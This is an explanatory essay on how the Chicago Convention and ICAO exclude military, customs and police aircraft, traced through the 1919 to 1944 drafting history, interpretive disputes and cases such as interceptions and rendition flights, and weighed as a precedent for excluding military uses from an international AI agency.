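# The state aircraft exclusion in the Chicago Convention as a precedent for an ICAO-style AI agency

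## How the Chicago Convention and ICAO work

The *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), known as the Chicago Convention, is the basic treaty governing international air travel. Fifty-four states negotiated it in Chicago during the Second World War, and 52 had signed it when the conference closed on 7 December 1944. It came into force on 4 April 1947 and set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, based in Montreal. ICAO now has 193 member states and more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, the technical rules on aircraft, crews, airports and air traffic control that its members put into national law.

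Under Article 1 of the Chicago Convention, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. Under Article 6, a foreign airline needs a state's permission to run a scheduled service into its territory, so Japan, for example, can refuse a Brazilian airline. The Convention also sets shared rules, so a government that does admit a foreign airliner need not examine its design, maintenance and pilots for itself.

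Article 3(a) makes the Chicago Convention "applicable only to civil aircraft". It excludes state aircraft, meaning those used in military, customs and police services. ICAO's standards therefore do not cover fighters or police helicopters, though governments must have due regard for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their state aircraft. The exclusion has roots in a 1919 treaty.

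Since 2023, a number of proposals have called for an international AI agency patterned on ICAO. The agency would set safety standards for AI and check the national regulators that enforce them. Its main concern would be general-purpose frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time and can be used for many tasks. Such a model consists of its weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model responds to a user. Anyone with a copy of the weights file and enough computing power can run the model, so a hospital and an air force can use the same one. This raises the question of whether the agency could leave military AI out of its mandate, as the Chicago Convention leaves out state aircraft. The answer depends a good deal on what ICAO does itself and what it leaves to its members.

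### How a standard comes about

Article 37 of the Chicago Convention commits member states to the highest practicable uniformity in their aviation rules. To that end, ICAO adopts standards on eleven listed subjects, including the rules of the air, crew licensing, airworthiness (an aircraft's fitness to fly) and accident investigation, and on other matters of safety and efficiency as they arise. Article 54 gives this task to the Council, a body of 36 states elected every three years by the Assembly of all member states. The Council issues the standards as annexes to the treaty, such as Annex 11 on air traffic services and Annex 13 on accident investigation.

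Most of the drafting happens below the Council. ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* describes a technical body of nineteen members that considers proposals and recommends them to the Council. A proposal usually takes about two years to be adopted, according to ICAO's *How long does it take for States to develop and agree on…*. Adoption requires the votes of two-thirds of the Council, or 24 states, under Article 90. The Council then sends the text to every member, and silence counts as consent. No parliament has to ratify the new rule, which takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of the members (97 at present) register their disapproval.

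ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 54 to Annex 11* (2025) illustrates the timetable. The Council adopted the amendment on 2 April 2025. Governments had until 4 August to register disapproval and until 27 October to tell ICAO where their own rules would differ.

The second of those deadlines comes from Article 38, which lets states depart from ICAO standards. A state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard, or that considers a different rule necessary, must notify ICAO of the difference immediately, or within sixty days if the Council has amended an existing standard. The Council then notifies all the other members, but no one has to approve the departure. Under Articles 39 and 40, however, an aircraft that falls short of an international airworthiness standard must carry a full list of its shortcomings on its certificate, and may fly abroad only with the permission of the states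 it enters.

This kind of arrangement works only if governments report their differences, and many do so badly. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that a little over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. About 80 per cent had trouble identifying the significant ones and publishing them in the national manual that pilots and airlines consult. The world's aviation rules are therefore less uniform than the count of 12,000 suggests, though nobody knows exactly by how much.

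An ICAO standard does not bind an airline directly either. The regulations that a state enforces are always national ones, according to ICAO's description of itself on the recruitment site Impactpool (*ICAO*).

### One airliner, from design approval to a landing abroad

Suppose that a Thai airline buys a new Airbus and wants to fly it to Los Angeles.

Before anyone can buy the aircraft, its manufacturer must show a regulator that the design is safe. For Airbus, that regulator is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which studies the design, follows the ground and flight tests and, if satisfied, issues a type certificate covering every aircraft built to that design. ICAO's airworthiness standards set the minimum that the regulator must require, but ICAO does not examine prototypes itself.

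The airline then registers its aircraft in Thailand, which gives the aircraft Thai nationality (Article 17). The aircraft cannot validly be registered in a second country at the same time (Article 18). Thailand is then responsible for it. The Thai authority issues a certificate of airworthiness for this particular aircraft, or validates one issued by another state (Article 31), and issues or validates the pilots' licences (Article 32). It also certifies the airline as an operator and must keep inspecting it for as long as the certificate lasts. If a Thai airline leased the aircraft to a company based in another country, Thailand could transfer some or all of these duties to that country by agreement (Article 83 bis).

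The United States becomes involved only at this stage, and must first permit the service. Article 33 then requires other states to accept the certificates and licences issued by the state of registry, provided that its requirements are equal to or above ICAO's minimum standards. The whole system depends on this mutual recognition rule. When the airliner lands in Los Angeles, American inspectors may search it and check its papers (Article 16), which include the registration, the airworthiness certificate, the crew's licences and the journey log (Article 29). They may not cause unreasonable delay, and they do not certify the aircraft again. A Thai air force transport landing at the same airport would have none of these obligations under the treaty, but it would need special authorisation from the United States to land.

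### What ICAO audits

The proviso in Article 33 is hard for the United States to apply, because a certificate does not show whether the authority that issued it does its job. In 1999, after a rise in accidents through the late 1980s and the 1990s, ICAO started the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme to provide that information. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the audits cover only governments, examining the legislation, resources and other capacities with which a state applies the standards, and do not cover airlines, airports or other operators.

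ICAO's auditors work from a fixed list of questions, 790 of them in the edition in use from 2022 to 2024. The questions run across eight areas, such as licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, and eight "critical elements" of oversight, from the existence of an adequate aviation law to the authority's record in getting known safety problems fixed. Where the auditors cannot obtain enough evidence of compliance, they mark the question "not satisfactory". Questions that do not apply, such as those on aircraft manufacturing in a country that makes none, drop out. The state's score, which ICAO calls effective implementation, is

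effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

so that a state with 600 applicable questions and 420 satisfactory answers scores 70 per cent.

At the end of 2024 the average was 68.67 per cent, up from 62.47 per cent ten years earlier, across the 159 states that had received at least one audit or similar check under the present method. Governments scored higher on writing rules than on following them through, averaging 78 per cent on primary legislation, 63 per cent on surveillance of the industry and 57 per cent on resolving safety issues. On resolving safety issues, the European and North Atlantic region scored about 70 per cent, and western and central Africa about 36. ICAO had never audited six members: Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen.

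It is harder to establish whether the audits have made flying safer. There have been fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than ICAO projects there would have been if the lowest accident rate of 1975 to 1999 had continued as traffic grew. But ICAO acknowledges that aircraft technology also improved over those years, and the comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of the audits. Among repeat audits in the past decade, ICAO counted 50 cases in which a state's score rose, by about 21 points on average, and 39 in which it fell, by about 15. Falls of that size suggest that a regulator can lose its competence fairly quickly, for instance when its inspectors leave for better-paid jobs in the industry, a problem that ICAO reports in 45 per cent of states.

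ICAO has a separate warning for the worst cases, called a "significant safety concern". It issues one when a state lets the holder of an authorisation keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation.

### What a failing state loses

ICAO can publish such a warning, but it has no power to close a country's airspace, shut down a route or condemn an airline for poor safety, as Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) explains. Under Article 54 the Council reports breaches of the treaty to the member states, and to the Assembly if the offender fails to act within a reasonable time. The sanction governments fear comes from other governments, which control access to their own airports.

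ICAO imposed a significant safety concern on Thailand in 2015 over inadequate oversight of its airlines and lifted it in October 2017, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, followed ICAO by downgrading Thailand in its own rating scheme. The scheme measures a country's authority against the same eight critical elements and deliberately does not assess individual airlines, according to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*. Airlines from a Category 1 country may open services to the United States and sell seats jointly with American carriers. Those from a Category 2 country may not start any new service, as the FAA explained when it revised its rating of Pakistan. So the imaginary Thai airline could not have opened its Los Angeles route while Thailand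 was in Category 2, however well it maintained its Airbus. Bangladesh was in Category 2 in April 2025, according to FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025).

The European Union goes further and bars airlines outright. Its Air Safety List held 154 airlines after the June 2026 update, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries whose authorities the European Commission considers unable to oversee them, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026). Tanzania joined those countries in 2025, and the ban covered every airline its authority certifies, including the flag carrier, Air Tanzania.

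The Europeans also inspect individual airlines when they see reason to, which ICAO does not do. According to a Commission regulation, the European agency's inspectors visited TAAG Angola Airlines in April 2025 and found serious non-compliance. They also concluded that the Angolan authority's supervision of the airline was incomplete and below international standards. Recognition under Article 33 is thus a presumption that a government can test if it has enough inspectors of its own.

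The pressure these bans put on governments varies. Thailand took two years to clear its ICAO warning, while Kyrgyzstan stayed on the European list for twenty years, until the Commission removed all its airlines in June 2026 in recognition of better oversight (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). A ban presumably puts the most pressure on a country whose airlines earn much of their revenue in the market that shuts them out. ICAO's standards have force largely because airlines want to fly to the United States and the European Union.

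### Disputes between states

The Council also decides disputes between states about the meaning or application of the Chicago Convention and its annexes. Any state involved may bring a dispute to the Council if negotiation fails (Article 84). Council members that are parties to the dispute do not vote. The losing side has sixty days to appeal, either to an arbitral tribunal that the parties agree on or to the Permanent Court of International Justice, which the International Court of Justice replaced in 1946. The International Court's judgment is final and binding.

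The penalties are severe on paper. If the Council decides that an airline is defying a final decision, every member state must bar that airline from its airspace (Article 87), and the Assembly must suspend the voting rights of a state in default (Article 88). But governments have brought only roughly ten disputes to the Council in eighty years. A likely reason is that the Council is made up of 36 governments with their own aviation interests and alliances.

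The procedure is also slow. When Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft in 2017, Qatar complained to the Council. The four states objected that the Council had no jurisdiction because the dispute was part of a wider political quarrel. The Council rejected the objection in 2018, and the International Court of Justice upheld that decision in July 2020. The governments settled the quarrel in January 2021, before the Council had ruled on whether the closures broke the treaty.

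## 1919 to 1944: how military aircraft were left out of the treaty

In the early 1900s, jurists already divided aircraft into public and private. The French government sent the European powers a questionnaire on air law in 1909, and most that replied agreed with this division. A conference in Paris the next year, the first formal diplomatic meeting on air navigation, defined public aircraft as those in the service of a state and under the orders of a commissioned official, and outlined special rules for military aircraft. The delegates adopted no treaty, but their drafts heavily influenced the one that followed the First World War, according to ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* (1994). ICAO's staff wrote the study after the international pilots' federation had complained for years that governments disagreed about which flights counted as state flights.

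### The Paris Convention of 1919

The 1919 *Convention Relating to International Air Navigation*, known as the Paris Convention, was fairly liberal towards private aircraft. Its members recognised each country's sovereignty over its airspace, but granted each other's aircraft "freedom of innocent passage" in peacetime, the right to cross a country without doing it harm. A government could close particular areas for military reasons.

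Article 30 of the Paris Convention classed military aircraft and those employed exclusively in state service, "such as posts, customs, police", as state aircraft, and all others as private. But it then treated every state aircraft as private unless it was a military, customs or police aircraft, so a government mail plane had to follow the same rules as an airliner. The Chicago Convention excludes the same three services today.

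Under Article 31, an aircraft was military if its commander was in military service and had been assigned to command it. Article 32 barred military aircraft from flying over or landing in another member's territory without special authorisation. In some cases, authorised military aircraft could enjoy the privileges that custom gives to visiting warships, which local police may not board or search. Customs and police aircraft had no such privileges and could cross a frontier only under arrangements between the governments concerned.

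The Paris Convention also set up a commission that could amend the technical annexes and bind every member to the changes. Unlike ICAO members today, governments had no right to file differences. ICAO's staff thought that under the looser Chicago system, a state would hesitate less to put its mail planes and other non-military aircraft under common rules.

### An attempt to define military aircraft by their performance

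The Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have military or naval air forces, so the Allies needed a way to tell German military aircraft from civil ones. Between 1919 and 1922, three committees of air experts, meeting in Paris, Geneva and Washington, each concluded that any measure that stopped civil aviation from being converted to military use would also hold it back. When the Allied Supreme Council asked one of the committees in 1920 to draw up rules anyway, its members replied that the task was impossible. The Council insisted, and after months of debate the experts produced what became known as the Nine Rules.

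The rules came into force in May 1922. *"Rendition Flights" and International Air Law* (Milde, 2008) gives the main thresholds. An aircraft was classed as military if it was a single-seater with an engine above 60 horsepower, or if it could climb above 4,000 metres fully loaded, fly faster than 170 kilometres an hour, or carry more than 600 kilograms including the crew and instruments. Civil aircraft soon passed these limits. Germany protested that many of the civil aircraft the Allies were flying over German territory were military by the Allies' own definition, and the Allies later abandoned the rules.

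Milde, a former director of ICAO's Legal Bureau, concludes that technical features alone will never settle whether an aircraft is civil or military. The engineers of 1922 based their limits on the aircraft they knew, and civil designers had commercial reasons to exceed them. Anyone who proposes to define military AI by a model's size or test scores would have to explain why those measures would work better than the 1922 limits.

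### The Havana Convention of 1928

The United States signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it. In 1928 it joined twenty other states of the western hemisphere in signing the Pan American Convention on Commercial Aviation at Havana. The Paris Convention had a chapter on the restrictions and privileges of military aircraft, but the Havana treaty applied exclusively to commercial aircraft, according to ICAO. The American proposal at Chicago in 1944 was also limited to civil aircraft.

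Vlasic (1955), in *The Grant of Passage and Exercise of Commercial Rights*, thought that having two treaties, one largely confined to Europe and the other to the Americas, added to the disorder of air law between the wars. The Chicago Convention replaced both.

### The argument at Chicago was about routes and fares

The Chicago conference opened on 1 November 1944, during the war. The Soviet Union had declined its invitation, objecting that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland were also invited. More than 400 delegates came, about 90 of them military officers, according to *An Historical Survey of International Air Law Since 1944*, by Sand, Lyon and Pratt.

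Delegations argued mainly about how much control an international body should have over commercial aviation. The United States, which had a practical monopoly on long-range transport planes, wanted airlines to fly wherever there was traffic. It proposed an agency with powers in technical matters and only an advisory role in economic ones. Britain feared that American airlines would take the market before anyone else had the aircraft to compete. It wanted an international authority to divide the flights on each route among countries and to fix fares.

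Canada sent the most detailed plan, in which regional councils would license airlines and review their fares. An airline could add capacity on a route once paying loads had filled more than 65 per cent of its existing capacity for a substantial time, and would have to cut capacity if the share filled stayed below 40 per cent.

The three governments tried to settle their differences in closed talks. Their joint draft of 20 November gave the new agency only an advisory role on economic questions and left the number of flights undecided. A special subcommittee then met ten times in eleven days and revised the text three times without producing a version everyone would accept. The conference finally moved most of the commercial questions from the main treaty into two separate agreements, one on transit rights and one on commercial rights. The second has almost no practical effect, because the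 United States itself withdrew from it in 1946. As a result, an airline still needs each government's permission to run a scheduled service.

### Plans for an international air force

Some wartime proposals went much further than regulating airlines. In the United States, a Professor Renner suggested that America, Britain, the Soviet Union and China should jointly dominate the air from thirteen strategic bases. Vlasic quotes the scholar Quincy Wright, who cited detailed studies suggesting that a fairly small international force of reconnaissance, combat and bombing planes could prevent aggression worldwide.

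There were also plans to put civil aviation under international ownership. Sand and colleagues trace that idea to the League of Nations disarmament conferences of 1932 to 1935. The concern was presumably the one that the experts had raised after the First World War, that a country could give up its bombers but keep a large fleet of transport aircraft and convert them into bombers. The British Labour Party published a plan, *Wings for Peace*, in April 1944. At Chicago, Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international body should own and operate the services on the world's main routes. The conference rejected this early on, which ICAO takes as a sign that most delegations did not want extensive international control.

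Canada's draft contained a more modest link to security. The world security organisation that the Allies were planning, which became the United Nations, could have asked the air authority to grant, suspend or revoke any airline's certificate immediately and without a hearing. Article 64 of the final text is much weaker. It allows ICAO to make arrangements with such an organisation on air matters that directly affect world security. The idea of a common air force went into the United Nations Charter instead. Under Article 45, members are to hold national air force contingents immediately available for joint action, but governments never concluded the agreements needed to supply them. Civil standards and military force therefore ended up with separate organisations.

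### What the records show about the exclusion

Neither the American nor the Canadian draft would have put military aircraft under the new agency's rules. The American draft applied only to civil aircraft. The Canadian draft repeated the Paris Convention's chapter on state aircraft with minor changes, and also excluded state aircraft from the right to fly across other countries. Britain had submitted a White Paper of general principles. The points Vlasic reports from it concern freedom of the air, routes, fares and licences. One of the White Paper's stated aims was to contribute to world security.

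The subcommittee on air navigation principles worked mainly from the American draft. On 10 November it suggested that a small drafting committee under John Cobb Cooper, an American lawyer, replace the Paris term "private aircraft" with "civil aircraft", write a definition of military aircraft that would cover armies, navies and air forces, and set out the position of military, customs and police aircraft in a separate section. The same day, Sweden proposed what became the due regard clause.

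Cooper's committee produced the present Article 3, which does not define military aircraft. According to ICAO's study, there is no official record of why the committee departed from the Paris text or the American draft. Milde could establish only that the delegates settled the wording "after considerable consultations with the military authorities" of the United States and Britain. His source was the conference's *Proceedings*, published by ICAO, which include a commentary on how each article developed. What the officers asked for is unknown. It is also uncertain what the American proposal said, since Milde describes it as a single sentence that left "civil aircraft" undefined, while ICAO's study quotes a definition from it.

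Cooper wrote in 1949 that the Convention was "purposely less definite than some of its predecessors", and that the drafters knew the language was vague but thought it more practical than earlier attempts to define military aircraft. This explanation is plausible given the failure of the Nine Rules. But it is one participant's account, written five years later, and it explains why the committee chose loose wording, not why the exclusion existed. When ICAO's Council discussed the study in 1993, Canada's representative said he had looked at Cooper's later writings and believed Cooper's opinion might have changed.

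The reason for the exclusion has to be inferred. Milde thinks governments have been hostile since the beginning of aviation to any international regulation of their military aircraft, which they regard as instruments and symbols of sovereignty. The circumstances fit this view. The delegates were negotiating during a world war, many of them were officers, and two earlier treaties had already set military aircraft apart, so probably few people at Chicago thought the exclusion needed defending. The drafting history is good evidence of what governments would accept in 1944, but it contains no argument that leaving out military aircraft was good for safety.

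### Article 3, paragraph by paragraph

Article 3(a) of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* limits the treaty, and so ICAO's standards, to civil aircraft. Article 3(b) classes as state aircraft those "used in military, customs and police services". Under the Paris rules, an aircraft was military if an officer detailed for the purpose commanded it, and a customs aircraft belonged to the state class only if it was exclusively employed in state service. Chicago dropped both conditions and refers only to use. According to Cooper, an aircraft's status depends on whether it is actually serving one of the three purposes at the time in question. Registration, ownership and markings matter only as evidence of use.

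If an army officer had flown ordinary mail across a border on his superiors' orders in 1925, the aircraft would have been military because of who commanded it. Under the Chicago Convention, its status would depend on whether the flight was part of a military service, so the same aircraft could be civil on one flight and state on the next. Lawyers still disagree about many such cases, and about whether the Convention's list of three services is complete.

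Article 3(c) forbids the state aircraft of one member to fly over another's territory, or land there, "without authorization by special agreement or otherwise". The Paris Convention had required special authorisation for military aircraft and separate arrangements for customs and police aircraft, and Chicago put all three under one rule. Civil aircraft have more freedom under Article 5, which lets a chartered airliner cross a member's territory without prior permission, though that member may require it to land. An air force transport on the same route needs permission first. Milde writes that states normally give permission through a treaty or diplomatic channels, and that clearance from an air traffic controller would not appear to be enough. A state aircraft that enters without permission may be intercepted and ordered to leave or land, and its government is responsible for the breach.

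This rule applies only as far as the outer limit of territorial waters, because Article 2 defines territory as land and the adjacent territorial sea. Military aircraft can therefore fly over the high seas without anyone's authorisation, in the same airspace as airliners.

Article 3(d) requires each member state to pay "due regard" to the safety of civil aircraft whenever it writes regulations for its own state aircraft. These regulations do not have to match ICAO's standards, and the Convention does not give anyone the task of checking them. What due regard requires in practice has been disputed ever since.

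Paragraph (a) makes the Convention inapplicable to state aircraft, yet paragraphs (c) and (d) lay down rules about them, which would have no effect if (a) removed state aircraft from the treaty altogether. The paragraphs are consistent if (a) settles which aircraft have to meet the treaty's requirements on such things as certificates, licences and inspections, while (c) and (d) are promises that governments make to each other. An air force transport does not need an ICAO-standard certificate of airworthiness, but a government that sends one across a border without permission has broken the Chicago Convention. Milde believes that any member could take such a breach to the Council, which would have to consider it, although ICAO generally has no jurisdiction over military aircraft.

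The negotiators thus excluded state aircraft from the treaty but still placed two duties on the governments that fly them. The duties protect a state's control of its own airspace and the safety of its airliners, which almost every state at Chicago wanted. Neither duty requires an air force to open its aircraft or procedures to foreign inspection, which probably made them easier to accept.

### Military interests elsewhere in the Convention

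Four other articles deal with security or war, and they affect civil aviation directly.

Article 4 commits each member not to use civil aviation for any purpose inconsistent with the aims of the Convention. Its drafters wanted to prevent governments from using civil aviation to threaten other nations, and based the wording on the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war. The article thus addresses the old fear that a country could build up air power under a civil label. Milde reported in 2008 that nobody had ever applied it in ICAO's history. There is no agreed definition of "misuse", the word in the article's heading, or "abuse", the word in the preamble.

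Article 9 is more useful in practice to armed forces. A government may restrict or prohibit flying over parts of its territory for reasons of military necessity or public safety, for instance around a missile range. It must treat foreign airlines on scheduled international services in the same way as its own, but this rule doesn't cover domestic flights, so it could apparently leave the area open to them. It must also keep the area to a reasonable size and location, and notify the other members and ICAO. In an emergency or other exceptional circumstances, it may immediately but temporarily close its whole airspace, provided the closure applies equally to aircraft of all other nationalities.

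Under Article 35, an aircraft engaged in international navigation may carry munitions or implements of war into or over a country only with that country's permission. Each government decides what counts as munitions, after giving due consideration to ICAO's recommendations. The treaty would have little need for a rule about carrying weapons on civil aircraft if Article 3(b) made every aircraft with weapons in its hold a state aircraft. ICAO's staff concluded that such cargo does not by itself make an aircraft a state aircraft.

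Under Article 89, the Convention does not affect the freedom of action of states affected by war, whether they are fighting or neutral. The Paris Convention had a similar clause, but Chicago extended the principle to any member that declares a national emergency and notifies the Council. The article does not require the Council's approval. A state can therefore free itself from obligations towards civil aircraft when its armed forces are most likely to endanger them.

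## After 1947: deciding which aircraft count as state aircraft

When the Chicago Convention came into force in 1947, nobody had defined the phrase "used in military, customs and police services", and no ICAO body interpreted it for more than forty years. Airline pilots pressed for an answer because a charter crew could cross a border without asking permission, as Article 5 allows civil aircraft to do, and then be forced to land and prosecuted if the government there regarded theirs as a state flight.

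The pilots' federation took the problem to ICAO's Assembly in 1986, but the Assembly postponed it. In 1989 the Assembly's Legal Commission rejected a second attempt by 25 votes to 21. A third attempt, in 1992, led to a study of civil and state aircraft by ICAO's staff. They finished it in 1993, and ICAO still refers governments to it.

### The use test and its rivals

The study endorsed the use test, under which an aircraft's status depends on what it is doing at the time, as Cooper had written in 1949. It judged the alternatives inferior.

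Ownership would be a simpler test, but it would put government-owned airlines, and with them a large part of ordinary air travel, outside ICAO's standards. When ICAO's Council discussed the study in 1993, the Russian representative said his country still referred to every aircraft in Aeroflot's fleet as a "state" aircraft. Yet Aeroflot was carrying ordinary passengers, and Russia reported the airline's operations to ICAO as civil.

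Pakistan's representative wanted registration to decide whether an aircraft was a state aircraft, with other states free to challenge any misuse. Registration lets everyone know an aircraft's status before it takes off. But each government keeps its own register, so it could obtain civil status for a military flight by registering the aircraft as civil. According to *State Aircraft* (2022), an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, air traffic managers treat any aircraft on a military register as a state aircraft, and they also count civil-registered aircraft working for the military, customs or police.

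The crew does not reliably show whether an aircraft is a state aircraft either, although the Paris Convention relied on the commander. A military crew can fly paying passengers, and a civilian crew can fly soldiers into a war. Cargo does not settle the question, since Article 35 allows civil aircraft to carry munitions with the permission of the state whose territory they enter.

By contrast, the 1982 law of the sea convention, which Milde quotes, defines a warship as one that belongs to a state's armed forces, bears their markings, has a commissioned officer in command and carries a crew under military discipline. Milde thought a similar definition would improve on Article 3, but conceded that it would misclassify a military aircraft on a non-military mission. His example is an undocumented story about an unarmed F-18 fighter that a military officer flew on a civil flight plan to deliver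 a rare serum to a patient in another country. Under the use test, that fighter could arguably count as a civil aircraft.

ICAO's staff proposed applying the test by looking at all the circumstances of a flight, and listed eleven factors: the cargo, the owner, the passengers, the registration and markings, the crew, the operator, the degree of control by the military, customs or police, the secrecy of the flight, the documents on board, the customs clearances, and whether the route leads to or over an area of conflict. The list is open-ended, and the weight of each factor varies with the case. A government needs to know the facts of a flight to apply the test, but the government whose airspace the aircraft is crossing often knows the least about them.

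### Whether the three services are the only ones

ICAO's staff and Milde agree on the use test but disagree about two points in the wording of Article 3(b). The first is the word "deemed". Milde reads it as a presumption that a government could rebut with evidence that a particular aircraft in military service was civil. ICAO's staff read "shall be deemed" as mandatory, arguing that the drafters would have written "may be deemed" if they had wanted exceptions.

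The second disagreement, which has more practical effect, is over whether military, customs and police services are the only ones whose aircraft count as state aircraft. Governments also fly aircraft for coastguards, rescue services, mapping, disaster relief and the transport of ministers. Milde considers the three listed services to be examples, so these other aircraft could be state aircraft too. According to ICAO's staff, the predominant view is that the list is complete and all other aircraft are civil.

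The argument for Milde's view is that the Chicago Convention regulates aircraft in much more detail than the Paris Convention, and governments would not have agreed to put all their official aircraft under it. ICAO's staff replied that the Paris Convention already applied its rules for private aircraft to these aircraft, and nothing in the records suggests that the drafters at Chicago meant to change this. Five later agreements, including the treaties on hijacking and sabotage, also exclude only aircraft used in military, customs and police services. The staff's reading fits the text better. The staff also pointed out that the classification applies only for the purposes of the Chicago Convention, so it does not affect any immunity that a government aircraft has under other law.

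### Soldiers on airliners and presidents on air force planes

Many governments have plans, backed by legislation, to use airliners and their civilian crews in a military airlift. An army might charter an airliner to take troops to a base abroad. The owner is a private company, the aircraft is on the civil register, the pilots are civilians and the documents are in order. But every passenger is a soldier, the public cannot buy a ticket, and the army decides where and when the aircraft goes. Some of ICAO's eleven factors favor civil status and others favor state status, and the study does not specify which should prevail. The case for state status is presumably strong if the flight is secret and its destination is a war zone.

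If the same airline sells thirty seats on a scheduled flight to soldiers, the flight looks civil, since the public can still use it. The difficult cases fall between these two. Canada told the Council that the use test was clear except for flights with both civil and state purposes. Flights for the United Nations raise similar doubts, because an aircraft gains no special status under the Convention when an international organisation charters it.

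The treaties on airlines' liability to passengers avoid some of this difficulty. Under the 1999 Montreal Convention, a state may declare that the rules do not apply when its military authorities have reserved the whole capacity of an aircraft that the state has registered or leased. Without that declaration, the rules cover military charters. Checking whether the military has reserved a whole aircraft is much easier than weighing eleven factors, but it settles only who pays compensation.

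Article 3(b) names military, customs and police services but does not mention flights carrying heads of state. If that list is complete, a flight carrying a president is civil, because it performs none of the three services. ICAO's flight plan codes fit this reading, since they use STATE for flights on military, customs or police work and a separate code, HEAD, for flights with head of state status.

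However, the aircraft often belongs to an air force. In April 1996 a United States Air Force CT-43A, a military Boeing 737, crashed at Dubrovnik in Croatia with VIP passengers on board. According to Milde, the Croatian accident report classified it as a civil aircraft under Article 3 because it was not flying for military purposes. The classification mattered because ICAO's rules on accident investigation do not bind governments when a state aircraft crashes. Under the air traffic managers' definition, the same aircraft would have been a state aircraft because it was on a military register.

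### Two interceptions

Two incidents in the 1980s show how governments used the distinction in a dispute. On 10 October 1985, American fighters intercepted EgyptAir flight 2843 from Cairo to Tunis and forced it to land in Sicily. It was carrying, under armed escort, men suspected of involvement in hijacking the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro*. The captain believed that he was flying a civil "charter VIP flight". The United States argued that it was a state aircraft, citing the mission's exclusively governmental purpose, the armed military personnel on board and the secrecy. Egypt did not raise the matter at ICAO. Milde takes this as recognition that it was a state aircraft, though Egypt may also have had political reasons for staying silent.

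On 4 February 1986, Israeli fighters intercepted a Libyan Arab Airlines aircraft over international waters as it took Syrian officials from Tripoli to Damascus. Libya complained to ICAO's Council and submitted evidence that included the aircraft's civil registration and airworthiness certificates. Israel replied that the plane was a state aircraft and that the Council therefore had no jurisdiction. Several Council members also doubted that the aircraft was civil. Later that month the Council nevertheless condemned Israel for an act against international civil aviation.

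In both cases, the government that had intercepted the aircraft argued that it was a state aircraft. The aircraft had similar passengers and purposes, but the outcomes differed, and it is hard to say how much the legal test contributed to either outcome. A court or independent investigator might have weighed the factors one by one, but the only body that decided either case was a council of governments, which also had to consider their relations with Israel and Libya.

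### The rendition flights

After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA flew terrorism suspects from one country to another without trial, a practice known as extraordinary rendition. In 2008, Milde analysed these flights in an expert opinion for REDRESS, an organisation that supports survivors of torture. He relied on press reports for the facts.

The aircraft were business jets, including fourteen-seat Gulfstreams and a Boeing 737 fitted with 32 seats. They had American civil registrations and no airline's name or logo. Some apparently belonged to private companies, which the press took to be fronts for the security agencies. The registration numbers changed over time, in one case repeatedly. Several of the aircraft landed in European countries and on Diego Garcia, an island under British rule.

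These were civil aircraft by design, markings, ownership and crew, but Milde concluded that they were state aircraft because the authorities were using them secretly for "police/security services". This is a plausible application of the use test, but it depends on how one reads the list in Article 3(b). The CIA is an intelligence agency, and intelligence is not one of the three services listed. If the list is complete, as ICAO's staff believe, Milde's conclusion requires moving prisoners to count as police work. Milde believes the three services are only examples, which would remove that requirement.

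The United States avoided asking permission by presenting the flights as civil. A private jet without paying passengers generally needs only to file a flight plan before crossing another country or stopping there to refuel. A state aircraft generally needs separate diplomatic clearance for each flight, as Stewart (2021) explains in *Freedom of overflight*. Requesting clearance would have revealed to the host government that the flight was official and obliged it to consent or refuse. Civil status may also have suited any host government that knew the flights were official, since it could say it had only let a private aircraft refuel.

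Civil status also came with duties. The crew had to file an accurate flight plan and carry a journey log and a list of passengers, and the authorities on the ground could search the aircraft. Milde concluded that the operators had misrepresented the flights in their flight plans, and thought they might have falsified the other documents. He also thought a government could have required a statement that nobody on board was travelling against their will, and intervened if it found a prisoner. The use test relies on honest declarations unless somebody inspects the aircraft, and an AI agency that adopted it would have the same problem.

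If Milde is right, ICAO's standards did not apply to the flights, but the United States broke Article 3(c) whenever one entered another country without authorisation. Given ICAO's practice, he thought governments were unlikely to take the breach to the Council.

### Why ICAO never adopted a firmer rule

ICAO's staff recommended that the Council adopt an official interpretation of Article 3, stating that the three services were the complete list and setting out the eleven factors. They advised against leaving the article as it was. They also advised against amending it, because 121 of the 181 member states would have had to ratify the change. After thirteen years, a 1980 amendment on leased aircraft had only 76 of the 98 ratifications it needed.

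They also suggested that the operator, which usually knows the facts best, should declare an aircraft's status in the flight plan. The country being overflown could still disagree, but a crew that had relied on the operator's declaration would have some evidence that it had not knowingly flown a state aircraft without permission.

Council members disagreed about whether the vagueness was a defect. Russia's representative did not want each state to interpret the terms for itself, because this had already had tragic consequences. Argentina's representative liked the definition because it left the decision to states, and Ecuador's praised its breadth for respecting their sovereignty. India's warned against seeking "mathematical precision". The Council sent the study to ICAO's Legal Committee, which took no action in 1994.

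Poland and nine other European states tried again in a paper for ICAO's Legal Committee, *State/Civil Aircraft Definition and Its Impact on Aviation* (2015). They wanted more precise criteria for flights with mixed purposes, and an agreed rule on who determines each flight's status and how they inform others. They also raised the possibility of extending the Council's regulatory power to some matters that concern both civil and military aviation.

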